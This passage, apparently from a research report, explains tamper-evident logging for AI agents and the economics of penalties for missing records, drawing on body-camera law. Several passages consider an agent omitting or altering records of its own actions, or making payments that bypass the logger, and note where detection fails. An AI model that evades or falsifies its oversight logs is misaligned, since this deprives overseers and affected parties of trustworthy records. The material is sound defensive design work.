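In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) instead assumed that the log's owner may be dishonest from the first day. They had the owner publish a signed summary of the log after every new entry and answer challenges from auditors.

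Answering such challenges with a plain hash chain can take a lot of data, because the owner has to supply every link between an entry and the latest hash to prove that the entry belongs to the chain. Crosby and Wallach arranged the hashes in a tree instead. In a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry to get h₁ to h₈. It then hashes these in pairs, so h₁ and h₂ give h₁₂, and h₃ and h₄ give h₃₄. Hashing those results in pairs gives h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆₇₈, and hashing those two together gives a single value called the root.

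Suppose the supplier has the root and a copy of entry 3, which concerns an email it received. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the owner sends the supplier three hashes:

| Step | Owner supplies | Supplier computes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | h₃, from its copy of entry 3 |
| 2 | h₄ | h₃₄ |
| 3 | h₁₂ | h₁₂₃₄ |
| 4 | h₅₆₇₈ | The root |

If the last result matches the root that the supplier already holds, entry 3 is in the log exactly as the supplier has it. This check, called an inclusion proof, takes three hashes for a log of eight entries because 2³ is 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a billion entries needs about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is roughly 1.07 billion. At 32 bytes each, they total 960 bytes, about the size of a long paragraph of text.

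Crosby and Wallach's prototype needed somewhat more than this minimum. Its proof for one entry in a log of 80 million was 3 KB, compared with 800 MB for a hash chain. In 2009, it could add 1,750 entries a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if another machine handled the signatures.

Inclusion proofs also help with privacy, because the supplier can check its own entry without reading the other seven. It learns only their hashes. But if entry 4 could contain only the word "approved" or "refused", the supplier could hash both words and see which one matches h₄. Designers can prevent this by adding a random number to each entry before hashing it.

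Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to label the tree's branches so that the owner can delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. For example, a company could delete records of file reads after six months and show an auditor that it had kept every payment record.

### Two versions of the same log

An inclusion proof is checked against one root, but the root changes whenever the log grows. The owner must therefore also be able to show that today's log extends yesterday's. Suppose the log had four entries yesterday and has eight today. The auditor kept yesterday's root, h₁₂₃₄. The owner supplies h₅₆₇₈, and the auditor hashes the two together. If the result is today's root, the first four entries have not changed. Cryptographers call this a consistency proof. It usually takes a few more hashes, because the old log rarely fills exactly half of the new tree.

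A consistency proof fails if the owner altered any entry, provided that the auditor kept a root from before the change. A random sample can easily miss a few altered entries.

A dishonest owner can still keep two logs. Suppose the purchasing company wants to get out of the order. It could show the supplier a log with no approval and argue that the agent acted without authority, while showing its auditors a log in which the manager approved everything. Each log would stay consistent with its earlier versions and pass every check. The supplier and the auditors would discover the deception only by comparing roots.

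Crosby and Wallach suggest that people who receive roots pass them on to several auditors, or that the owner publish them where everybody sees the same values. Another solution is to use witnesses, independent organisations that sign a new root only after checking that it is consistent with the last one they signed. Readers then reject any root without enough signatures. If four of five witnesses must sign each root, two conflicting roots would need eight signatures, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness would refuse to do. The witnesses see only hashes, so the company does not have to show them the log's contents.

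Certificate Transparency is the best-known working example of a public tree-structured log. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. A careless or hacked authority might issue a certificate for the bank's address to an impostor, and the bank would have no way of knowing. Certificate authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for any it did not request. The logs use the kind of tree that Crosby and Wallach described, as Nordberg (2014) explained in *Auditable logs?*, a post to a cryptography mailing list.

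Certificate Transparency has two advantages that most agent logs lack. Banks have a strong reason to search the logs for false certificates in their own names. Major browsers also reject public certificates that come without a log operator's signed promise to log them, so an unlogged certificate is of little use to an impostor.

Deployers and their business partners could copy the second feature. A bank could refuse any payment from an agent that arrives without a signed receipt from an independent log. An unrecorded payment would fail, whereas now it can go through without anyone noticing the missing entry. This requirement would make payments depend on the log being available, and it would not cover actions such as reading a file, which no outsider has to accept. Someone would also still have to check that the log's operator kept its promises.

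### What the protection costs

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these methods in a system for AI agents. The fields in each entry include the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what the software actually ran and what changed. The system links the entries in a hash chain and groups them into trees of 100. It derives a value from each tree's root and publishes it on a blockchain, a public record that many computers hold and no single party can rewrite. The entries stay private.

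The full system took 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per action, which the paper's summary reports as added overhead. Plain logging already took 20 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Most of the extra bytes came from the more detailed fields. About one action in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds, because the system had to close a tree and sign a transaction. Nian and colleagues report a much longer typical delay of 8.3 milliseconds, but theirs includes checking each action before it happens. Any of these delays would be hard to notice in an agent that waits seconds for a language model to reply.

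Until the system publishes a group's root, an intruder or a dishonest owner can still rewrite the entries in it. Publishing more often shortens this period but costs more. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimated the cost for 100,000 actions, assuming one action a second:

| Actions per published root | Longest wait for publication | Cost on a low-fee network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $22.95 |
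| 100 | 100 seconds | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $0.23 |

These amounts are estimates, made by multiplying the computing work measured on a test network by assumed prices, so nobody paid them. On the main Ethereum network, the $2.30 estimate would have been $6,885.

The detection test involved editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The hash chain alone missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding the tree fixed this, but the system could detect a second version of the log only once it published the tree's roots. The complete system caught every change and raised no false alarms. The test was mainly a check on the code, since the mathematics guarantees detection if the code is correct and the evidence survives.

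The detailed fields may help investigators more than the cryptography does. When Bindschaedler and colleagues searched a plain log for a particular policy check, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. Searching the structured fields returned only the correct one. They used simulated incidents and compared against a very basic log, so the advantage over a good commercial product would probably be smaller.

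Most companies don't need a blockchain for this. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that an agreed auditor or timestamping service may be cheaper and simpler, and that a public chain is worth using mainly when the parties have no intermediary they both trust. The purchasing company could name an auditor in its contract with the supplier. Publishing a root does not preserve the log. If the company loses the entries and nobody else has a copy, the root shows only that a log once existed.

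Logs are harder to protect when software has to record far more events. Zhao and colleagues logged system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system, such as to open a file. In their stress tests, an earlier tamper-evident system, QuickLog2, could not keep up and lost between 31% and 98% of the log data. Their own system, Nitro, lost between 0% and 2.2%.

They also added Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger with no protection against tampering. The original eAudit lost at most 4.9% of its data, while the protected version lost between 10% and 52%. A company that adds signatures to an existing log could therefore make tampering detectable but lose many more entries. The tests used extreme loads, far above what an agent making one tool call a second would produce. But a deployer running thousands of agents should test its log at full load.

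A variant of Nitro saves time by discarding repeated events before it tags them. This is sensible for system calls, which are often redundant. But in a payment log, it could hide the mistake an investigator is looking for, such as two identical payments within a second.

### A proposed format for agent logs

Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* proposes a common format for agent logs. It is an individual's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. When Sharif posted the first version in March 2026, the IETF's page showed no formal backing for it. The August version expires in February 2027.

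Each record has twelve mandatory fields, including the time, agent, type of action, outcome and hash of the previous record. One field states whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. If a policy check blocks an action, the record must come first, because a later one would not prove the check stopped anything. For high-risk systems, the draft requires a record of the authorisation before any payment or message, and a record of the result should follow.

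Sharif recognises that an agent could omit or change records of its own actions. For agents whose identity an outside authority has verified, Sharif's draft recommends, but does not require, that a separate component write the log and sign it with its own key. Less trusted agents may record themselves. This seems backwards, since an independent recorder is more important for an agent that nobody has verified.

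The draft's privacy rule creates another difficulty because it bars records from containing the raw inputs and outputs of an action and allows only their hashes. In Sharif's example, an agent transfers £500, and the log shows the amount and the approval but not the recipient. An investigator who obtains the payment instruction from another system can hash it and check it against the logged hash, but the logged hash is almost useless if the company has deleted that copy.

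If privacy law requires a company to delete a record, the draft requires it to leave a marker with the date, the reason and the original record's hash, so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. The marker makes the deletion visible, but the company could give a false reason. An auditor should therefore count the markers and ask about any that replace records of disputed payments.

### Signatures that need replacing

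A company may have to keep payment records for many years, and the signature scheme it uses may become unsafe in that time. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the US government's newer post-quantum standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027.

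They did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell from the statement whether any particular log is at risk. Switching to the new standards may not be a permanent fix either. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematical case for two of those standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA, but did not find a practical attack. He also describes an advisory in which the US National Security Agency stressed that being able to replace cryptography matters as much as its strength.

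Replacing a log's signature scheme takes fairly little work if someone does it before the old scheme is broken, because one new signature on the latest root covers every entry beneath it. Suppose a company signs its roots in 2027 with a scheme that somebody breaks in 2031. A forger could then create a false root, sign it and date it 2027. But if an independent witness had signed the genuine root again in 2030 with a newer scheme, that signature would show that the root existed before the break. If the hash function itself became unsafe, the company would have to rehash the old entries with a new one.

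Sharif's format prescribes a single signature scheme, ECDSA P-256, and has no field for naming another, so changing the scheme would require a new version of the format. A logging rule should specify who must renew the signatures on old roots and require each signature to identify its scheme. Copies of the roots that outsiders already hold remain evidence of what the log contained even if someone can forge the owner's signature.

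### Testing the methods on police failures

Tamper-evident logging would have made little difference to most of the police failures described earlier:

| Police failure | What tamper-evident logging would do | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Officer never activates the camera | Nothing, since there is no recording to protect | Dispatch records |
| Officer stages a search, as in Baltimore | Protect the misleading video from changes | A recording that starts before the officer chooses |
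| Officer mutes the sound, or someone removes an antenna | Protect a recording with poor or no sound | Unannounced equipment checks |
| Officer covers the lens | Protect the useless picture | Other people's cameras |
| Camera fails with a "disk error" | Preserve the error message, but not explain it | Prompt inspection by a technician |
| System deletes footage because of a wrong tag | Show that the footage existed and when it disappeared | A second copy |
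| Police publish an edited video | Show that it differs from the original | Release of the full recording |
| Officer watches footage before giving a statement | Preserve the record of the viewing, if the system keeps one | Someone who reads that record |
| Department refuses to release footage | Nothing | A legal deadline and an outside custodian |

Nobody proved that an officer had altered a saved recording in any of the individual cases described earlier. Officers may rarely need to, since not recording is easier. Storage systems like Victoria's, which keep the original of every edited video, may also deter them. But investigators could easily have missed a skilful alteration, and tamper-evident storage would help to settle whether there were any.

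An action that never reaches the log is the hardest problem in agent logging too. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that their system cannot detect an action that bypasses the recorder. Sending every entry to an outside custodian does not solve this because, as *Accountability of Things* (2023) explains, a remote service cannot detect entries that someone suppresses before they are sent. The software could write an entry every minute even when the agent is idle, so that switching off the log would leave a visible gap. But an inspector could find the omission of a single payment only by checking the log against an independent list of events, such as the bank's records.

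Special hardware may eventually narrow the gap. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and produce a signed statement of exactly which program is running. A deployer could use this to prove that the software carrying out the agent's actions was a published version with logging built in. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this for future work and have not tested it. The agent would also have to be unable to act except through that software, since otherwise it could, for example, make payments that are never logged.

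A tamper-evident log protects a false entry just as well as a true one. If faulty software writes that the manager approved a new price when she did not, the chain will preserve the error. One remedy is for the manager to sign the approval with her own key, in a form that names the exact price, as Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend. The agent's software could not then invent an approval without her key. But her signature would look the same if she signed without reading or under pressure.

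A tamper-evident log reveals tampering only if someone checks it. Crosby and Wallach argue that a log is not tamper-evident if its owner knows that nobody will audit a particular entry. Victoria's police, for example, did not regularly review their audit logs. A program can verify an agent's log every hour at almost no cost, but a failed check is useful only if the alert reaches someone outside the team that controls the log who must investigate it.

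## Theory of penalties for missing records

A tamper-evident log cannot reveal an action that nobody recorded, so deployers also need a reason to record actions that might embarrass them. A penalty for missing records is the obvious one. The economics of law enforcement suggests that such penalties can be partly self-defeating, but that a modest penalty can work if the deployer must commit to logging early enough.

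### Why heavier penalties encourage hiding

According to a standard economic argument, governments can deter offences cheaply by combining large fines with few inspections. A fine of $1,000,000 with a 1% chance of being caught costs an offender as much on average as a fine of $100,000 with a 10% chance, but the larger fine requires fewer inspectors. *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (Malik, 1990) adds the possibility that offenders spend money to avoid getting caught. In this model, the highest possible fine is not always the best, because this spending is also a cost.

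Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, applied the idea to evidence. A longer sentence for securities fraud deters some people from committing it, but gives those who still do a stronger reason to hide it. Lawmakers can also punish the hiding, but that gives offenders more reason to conceal the hiding, and so on without end.

He illustrates this with a fine that is the same for a cover-up and for covering up the cover-up. In his example, an offender can spend another $1,000 to hide the original cover-up. This lowers the chance of a fine for the original cover-up by two percentage points but raises the chance of a fine for hiding it by one point. If the fine is $400,000, the offender gains $8,000 on average and loses $4,000, a net benefit of $4,000 before the $1,000 cost. Raising the fine to $1,000,000 increases that net benefit to $10,000, which makes the extra hiding more attractive.

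Lawmakers could in theory fix this by punishing each further layer of hiding more severely than the last, but investigators can rarely tell the layers apart. US sentencing guidelines did the reverse when Sanchirico wrote. A typical first offender faced about 18 months in prison for obstructing an investigation, about six more for obstructing the investigation into that obstruction, and apparently nothing extra for any further layer.

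Sanchirico therefore recommends relying more on procedures that make hiding less productive, though he would keep some penalties. For example, if employees secretly keep copies of documents to bargain with prosecutors later, an employer gains little by shredding the originals. Merely making hiding harder may not help, because offenders may try harder. A dishonest deployer might respond to a password on an agent's log by spending more time getting around it, but that time would be largely wasted if someone else held a copy.

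This theoretical argument assumes that people weigh what they would gain and lose by hiding evidence. A police officer who forgets to press record isn't weighing anything. The assumption fits a company's choice of logging software better, since someone usually makes that choice calmly and with a budget in mind. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, reach a similar conclusion from a model of AI audits, in which the violations that stronger auditing fails to deter are better hidden.

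### How large the penalty must be

Suppose a deployer is deciding whether to keep a log of an event, such as a payment by its agent. Let h be the chance that the event was harmful, F the liability that the log would then prove, v the value of a log that clears the deployer, and m the penalty for a missing log. Assume for now that anyone who would have requested the log notices if it is missing, and that nobody can prove liability without it.

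A deployer that keeps the log loses F if the event was harmful and gains v if it was not, so on average it loses hF and gains (1 − h)v. A deployer without a log loses m either way. Keeping the log therefore pays if

m ≥ hF − (1 − h)v

Suppose that h is 0.1, F is $1,000,000 and v is $50,000. The log then costs the deployer $100,000 on average through the harmful events and earns it $45,000 through the harmless ones, so the penalty must be at least $55,000. That is the answer before the event. As the deployer learns more about what happened, h changes and so does the penalty needed:

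| What the deployer knows when it decides | h | Smallest penalty that makes keeping the log pay |
|---|---|---|
| The event was harmless | 0 | None, because the log is worth $50,000 |
| Nothing yet | 0.1 | $55,000 |
| Something may have gone wrong | 0.5 | $475,000 |
| The event was harmful | 1 | $1,000,000 |

If the penalty for a missing log is $55,000 and the deployer can wait until an event is over to decide whether to keep the log, the deployer will keep every log that clears it and delete the log of a harmful event, saving $945,000. The remaining logs would make its agent look faultless.

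A penalty of $1,000,000 would prevent this, but small companies might be unable to pay it, and it would ruin a company that lost a log by accident. It would also be too low for an incident with a liability of $5,000,000. A better solution is to have the deployer commit to logging before anyone knows how the event will turn out. It could do this by immediately sending each entry to an independent third party, with no way to recall it. The deployer would then gain nothing by deleting its own copy, and a penalty of $55,000 would be enough to make it accept the arrangement.

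Police officers usually decide whether to record much later. An officer who presses the button on arrival may already know that the encounter is going badly. Phoenix's rule requires officers to turn on their cameras when they set out for a call, at which point they know less. But they can still mute the sound or stop recording later, so the rule only partly commits them to recording.

The formula also reproduces Sanchirico's main point. If lawmakers double the liability for the harm to $2,000,000, the penalty needed before the event rises from $55,000 to $155,000. Other evidence lowers the penalty needed. If the bank's and the supplier's records would prove the deployer's liability half the time without the log, a missing log saves the deployer only half as much on average. With liability at the original $1,000,000, the penalty needed then falls to $5,000 before the event and $500,000 once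 harm is known.

Some deployers would commit to logging without a penalty. With the original values of F and v, logging pays for itself if h is below about 4.8% ($50,000 ÷ $1,050,000). But h is the chance of harm among events whose logs someone would request, and people mostly request logs after something has gone wrong, so the share of all an agent's actions that go wrong is a poor estimate of h.

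### When nobody notices the gap

The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that someone notices every missing log. If someone notices only a quarter of them, the penalty has to quadruple, to $220,000 before the event and $4,000,000 after it, to have the same average effect, and if nobody notices any, no penalty is large enough.

People are more likely to notice a missing log than a single missing entry. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives an example in which an agent's log contains three emails, but an independent gateway shows that the agent sent four.

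Few deployers seem to have such an independent record. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen deployed agent frameworks and found that the only record each one kept was written by its own harness, the software that runs the agent. In the same study, AI models checked such records for faults, and the best one missed half of the alterations. A second recorder outside the harness revealed entries the harness had omitted and false entries it had added.

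Detecting invented entries matters because a penalty for missing logs gives deployers a reason to produce false ones, which is Sanchirico's second layer of hiding. A deployer that expects to pay $1,000,000 for a missing approval record might add one afterwards, and a regulator that checks only whether the record exists would accept it. Checking the log against an outside record, and the outside record against the log, makes both omissions and inventions less useful, so it should come before any increase in penalties.

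### Penalties in US law

US law already penalises missing records in several ways:

| Penalty | What triggers it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's inference of misconduct | An officer fails to activate a camera or tampers with it | The officer under investigation, or the officer's side in a lawsuit |
| Colorado's and New Jersey's presumptions in criminal cases | Missing footage that the law required | The prosecution |
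| New Jersey's presumption in civil cases | The same | The officer, agency or government that the plaintiff is suing |
| Court sanctions for lost electronic evidence | A party to a lawsuit loses relevant data | That party |
| Securities regulators' fines | A financial firm fails to keep business messages | The firm |

The Colorado General Assembly created the state's body camera rules in *SB20-217*. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes, if an officer fails to activate a camera as required or tampers with it, a court or investigator may, but need not, infer that the missing footage would have shown misconduct. The inference does not apply when the officer is the defendant in a criminal case.

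This kind of penalty is limited because it only raises the chance that the officer's side will be held liable. In the earlier example, if the inference matters only when the event was harmful, then before the event it would have to give the other side at least a 55% chance of proving liability without the log (0.1 × 55% × $1,000,000 = $55,000). Once harm is known, the chance would have to be 100%, which an inference that a jury may reject cannot provide. Sanchirico makes the same objection to adverse inferences in general. He calculates that raising the chance of a $500,000 penalty from 50% to 90% costs an offender only $200,000 on average, much less than the $500,000 at stake.

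Courts can go further. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank sued for helping with a fraud, repeatedly obstructed the plaintiff's requests for evidence. A Florida court first made the bank prove that it had not helped. When the obstruction continued, the court ordered the jury to treat the bank's involvement as established and decide only whether the plaintiff had relied on the fraud and suffered harm. This order came close to the certainty the formula requires, but Sanchirico considers the case atypical.

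The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act concerning law enforcement mobile video recording systems* creates two presumptions when officers break the recording or retention rules. A criminal defendant who "reasonably asserts" that evidence in their favour is missing gets a presumption that it existed, and so does a person suing over police misconduct. The other side can try to rebut either presumption. The act doesn't make the prosecution's other evidence inadmissible. According to *failure to activate body worn cameras* (2026), a legal blog post, a New Jersey court refused to exclude evidence over an inactive camera for this reason.

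The presumption can still matter a good deal. In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Shahaad I. Jones* (2023), a Newark officer said he had looked through a car's windscreen and seen a gun in a sleeping man's pocket. If he had not seen it, the search that produced the gun might have been illegal. The man denied that the gun was visible, and the police could not find the officer's footage. The trial judge accepted the officer's account without hearing witnesses and ruled that the presumption applied only at trial. The appeal court disagreed with both decisions because they could let the state benefit from its own failure to keep the video. It sent the case back for a hearing, where the man would still have to make a reasonable claim that the footage would have helped him.

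In such a case the prosecution bears the penalty, although the officer or the police department controlled the footage. An officer who cares about convictions has a reason to record, but one who has just hit someone without justification may prefer losing a drugs case to being found out. For that officer, m is close to zero however much the presumption weakens the prosecution's case. An AI logging rule would have the same defect if the penalty fell on an employee who had no say over the logging settings rather than on the company.

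Colorado also penalizes officers directly. If a court or a final internal investigation finds that an officer intentionally failed to activate a camera, the employer must discipline the officer, up to dismissal. If the officer also meant to conceal wrongdoing or obstruct justice, the state suspends the officer's certification for at least a year, or permanently revokes it if the incident involved a death or serious injury. The officer can regain certification early only if exonerated.

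Permanently losing a career is probably worse for an officer than the exposure of most things they would want to hide, but imposing that penalty requires proof of intent, and officers in the Chicago cases almost never admitted intent. Colorado's inference and presumption do not require such proof. The Colorado State Patrol tells its troopers that the presumption applies regardless of intent, and that failing to activate a working camera may itself lead to discipline.

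### How often anyone pays

Neither state's camera statute requires anyone to count how often courts apply its inference or presumptions. Appeals are a poor substitute for that count, because they tend to involve disputed points of law and don't include cases that prosecutors drop over missing footage.

Frequent penalties seem unlikely, since the US immigration agencies and Rio's police rarely enforced their camera rules. Even a severe statutory penalty is small on average if it is rarely imposed. An officer who sees a 2% chance of losing $50,000 faces an expected penalty of $1,000.

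Companies that lose electronic evidence during lawsuits seem to face a greater risk once the other side complains. Logikcull, which sells software for handling legal documents, reports these shares of motions over lost evidence that courts granted at least in part:

| Year | Share granted |
|---|---|
| 2007 | 23% |
| 2010 | 60% |
| 2014 | 63% |
| 2018 | 36% |

A 2015 amendment changed Rule 37(e), the federal court rule on lost electronic evidence, between the last two figures. The amendment may explain some of the fall, but lawyers may also have started filing weaker motions, or companies may have got better at preserving data. These figures don't include losses that nobody noticed. If the other side noticed and complained about 10% of losses, a 36% success rate would mean sanctions for only 3.6% of all losses.

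Many losses also carry no penalty because the records were deleted on an ordinary schedule. Sanchirico wrote in 2006 that destroying documents under an existing retention policy was generally neither a crime nor grounds for an adverse inference. A deployer could exploit a similar rule by deleting agent logs after 14 days, before most customers have found a mistake. A penalty for missing logs therefore has to come with a minimum storage period and a requirement that the deployer stop deleting relevant entries as soon as someone disputes an action.

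US securities regulators have also fined financial firms for failing to keep business messages that staff sent through unapproved channels. These fines are the closest real example of m, because they punish the missing record itself. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the messages concealed a crime, and the firm can't avoid a fine by showing that they were harmless. The Justice Department's memorandum, by contrast, makes poor records of AI use one consideration in a wider investigation.

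Such fines also fall on the party that can prevent records from going missing. A firm can decide in advance which devices and apps its staff may use for work, just as a deployer can decide which systems its agent may use. The regulator still has to find out that messages are missing, perhaps from an employee's phone or the recipient's copy.

### Honest failures

The main objection to all these penalties is that they punish honest mistakes. The Colorado Supreme Court's *People v. Havens* (2025) shows how serious the consequences can be. Officers arrested Thomas Havens in a motel car park and found drugs and a gun in his car. Officer Austin Modlin muted his camera during the search because colleagues were having personal conversations nearby. Colorado law lets officers avoid recording personal information unrelated to a case.

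Modlin then went inside to check Havens's room number and forgot to turn the sound back on. Havens had said he was in room 220, but the clerk said 223. Modlin used her answer to get a warrant for room 223, where officers found more drugs. Nothing else in the warrant application connected Havens to that room.

The trial judge barred Modlin from explaining the missing sound or repeating what the clerk had said, partly because prosecutors had not provided a report on the failure. Without the clerk's answer, the warrant had no basis, so the judge excluded everything found in the room. The Supreme Court reversed the decision in December 2025. It held that the presumption against unrecorded statements applied, but that prosecutors must have a chance to rebut it at a hearing. It left the outcome of that hearing to the trial judge.

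A rebuttable presumption is a reasonable compromise. The prosecution has to explain the gap, which is fair because the police caused it, but forgetting to press a button once doesn't have to decide the case. Modlin's claim that he forgot is weak evidence, since an officer with something to hide could say the same. The clerk's testimony or the motel's register would be much stronger because neither depends on him.

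The court also found that Colorado's statute does not require officers to explain a failure to activate or unmute a camera, so prosecutors may have to reconstruct the reason months later from an officer's memory. A logging rule for AI agents could avoid this by requiring the deployer to report a known gap within, say, two working days, while the technical evidence of the cause still exists.

Both states also have exceptions for officers who could not reasonably have recorded. In New Jersey, an officer facing an immediate threat may wait until the first reasonable opportunity to activate the camera. Colorado waives its inference and presumption if the camera malfunctioned and the officer either did not know or could not fix it before the incident, but the agency's records must show that the officer checked the camera at the start of the shift. Officers have to make this check before they know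 whether they will need the excuse, which makes it difficult to invent afterwards.

The same condition would work well for agents. A deployer could claim a malfunction only if the agent's log had passed a test before the task and the agent stopped once the software detected the fault. If the agent kept making payments for three hours after its log failed, the deployer could not make that claim, even if nobody caused the original fault.

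When deployers must decide in advance whether to log, accidental losses of records also cost them less. Suppose that accidents destroy 1% of a careful deployer's requested logs and that it can't prove the cause of any of them. A penalty of $1,000,000 per missing log would cost it an average of $10,000 per requested log, while a penalty of $55,000 would cost it $550. The higher penalty is necessary only if deployers can still decide after they know about the harm.

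Patterns across many events can help distinguish accidents from concealment. If a deployer's logs are missing for 1% of all its payments but for 10 of the 50 that customers disputed, chance is a very unlikely explanation. A single server failure could still have caused both the wrong payments and the missing logs, but then the gaps should cluster around the time of the failure and include payments that nobody disputed.
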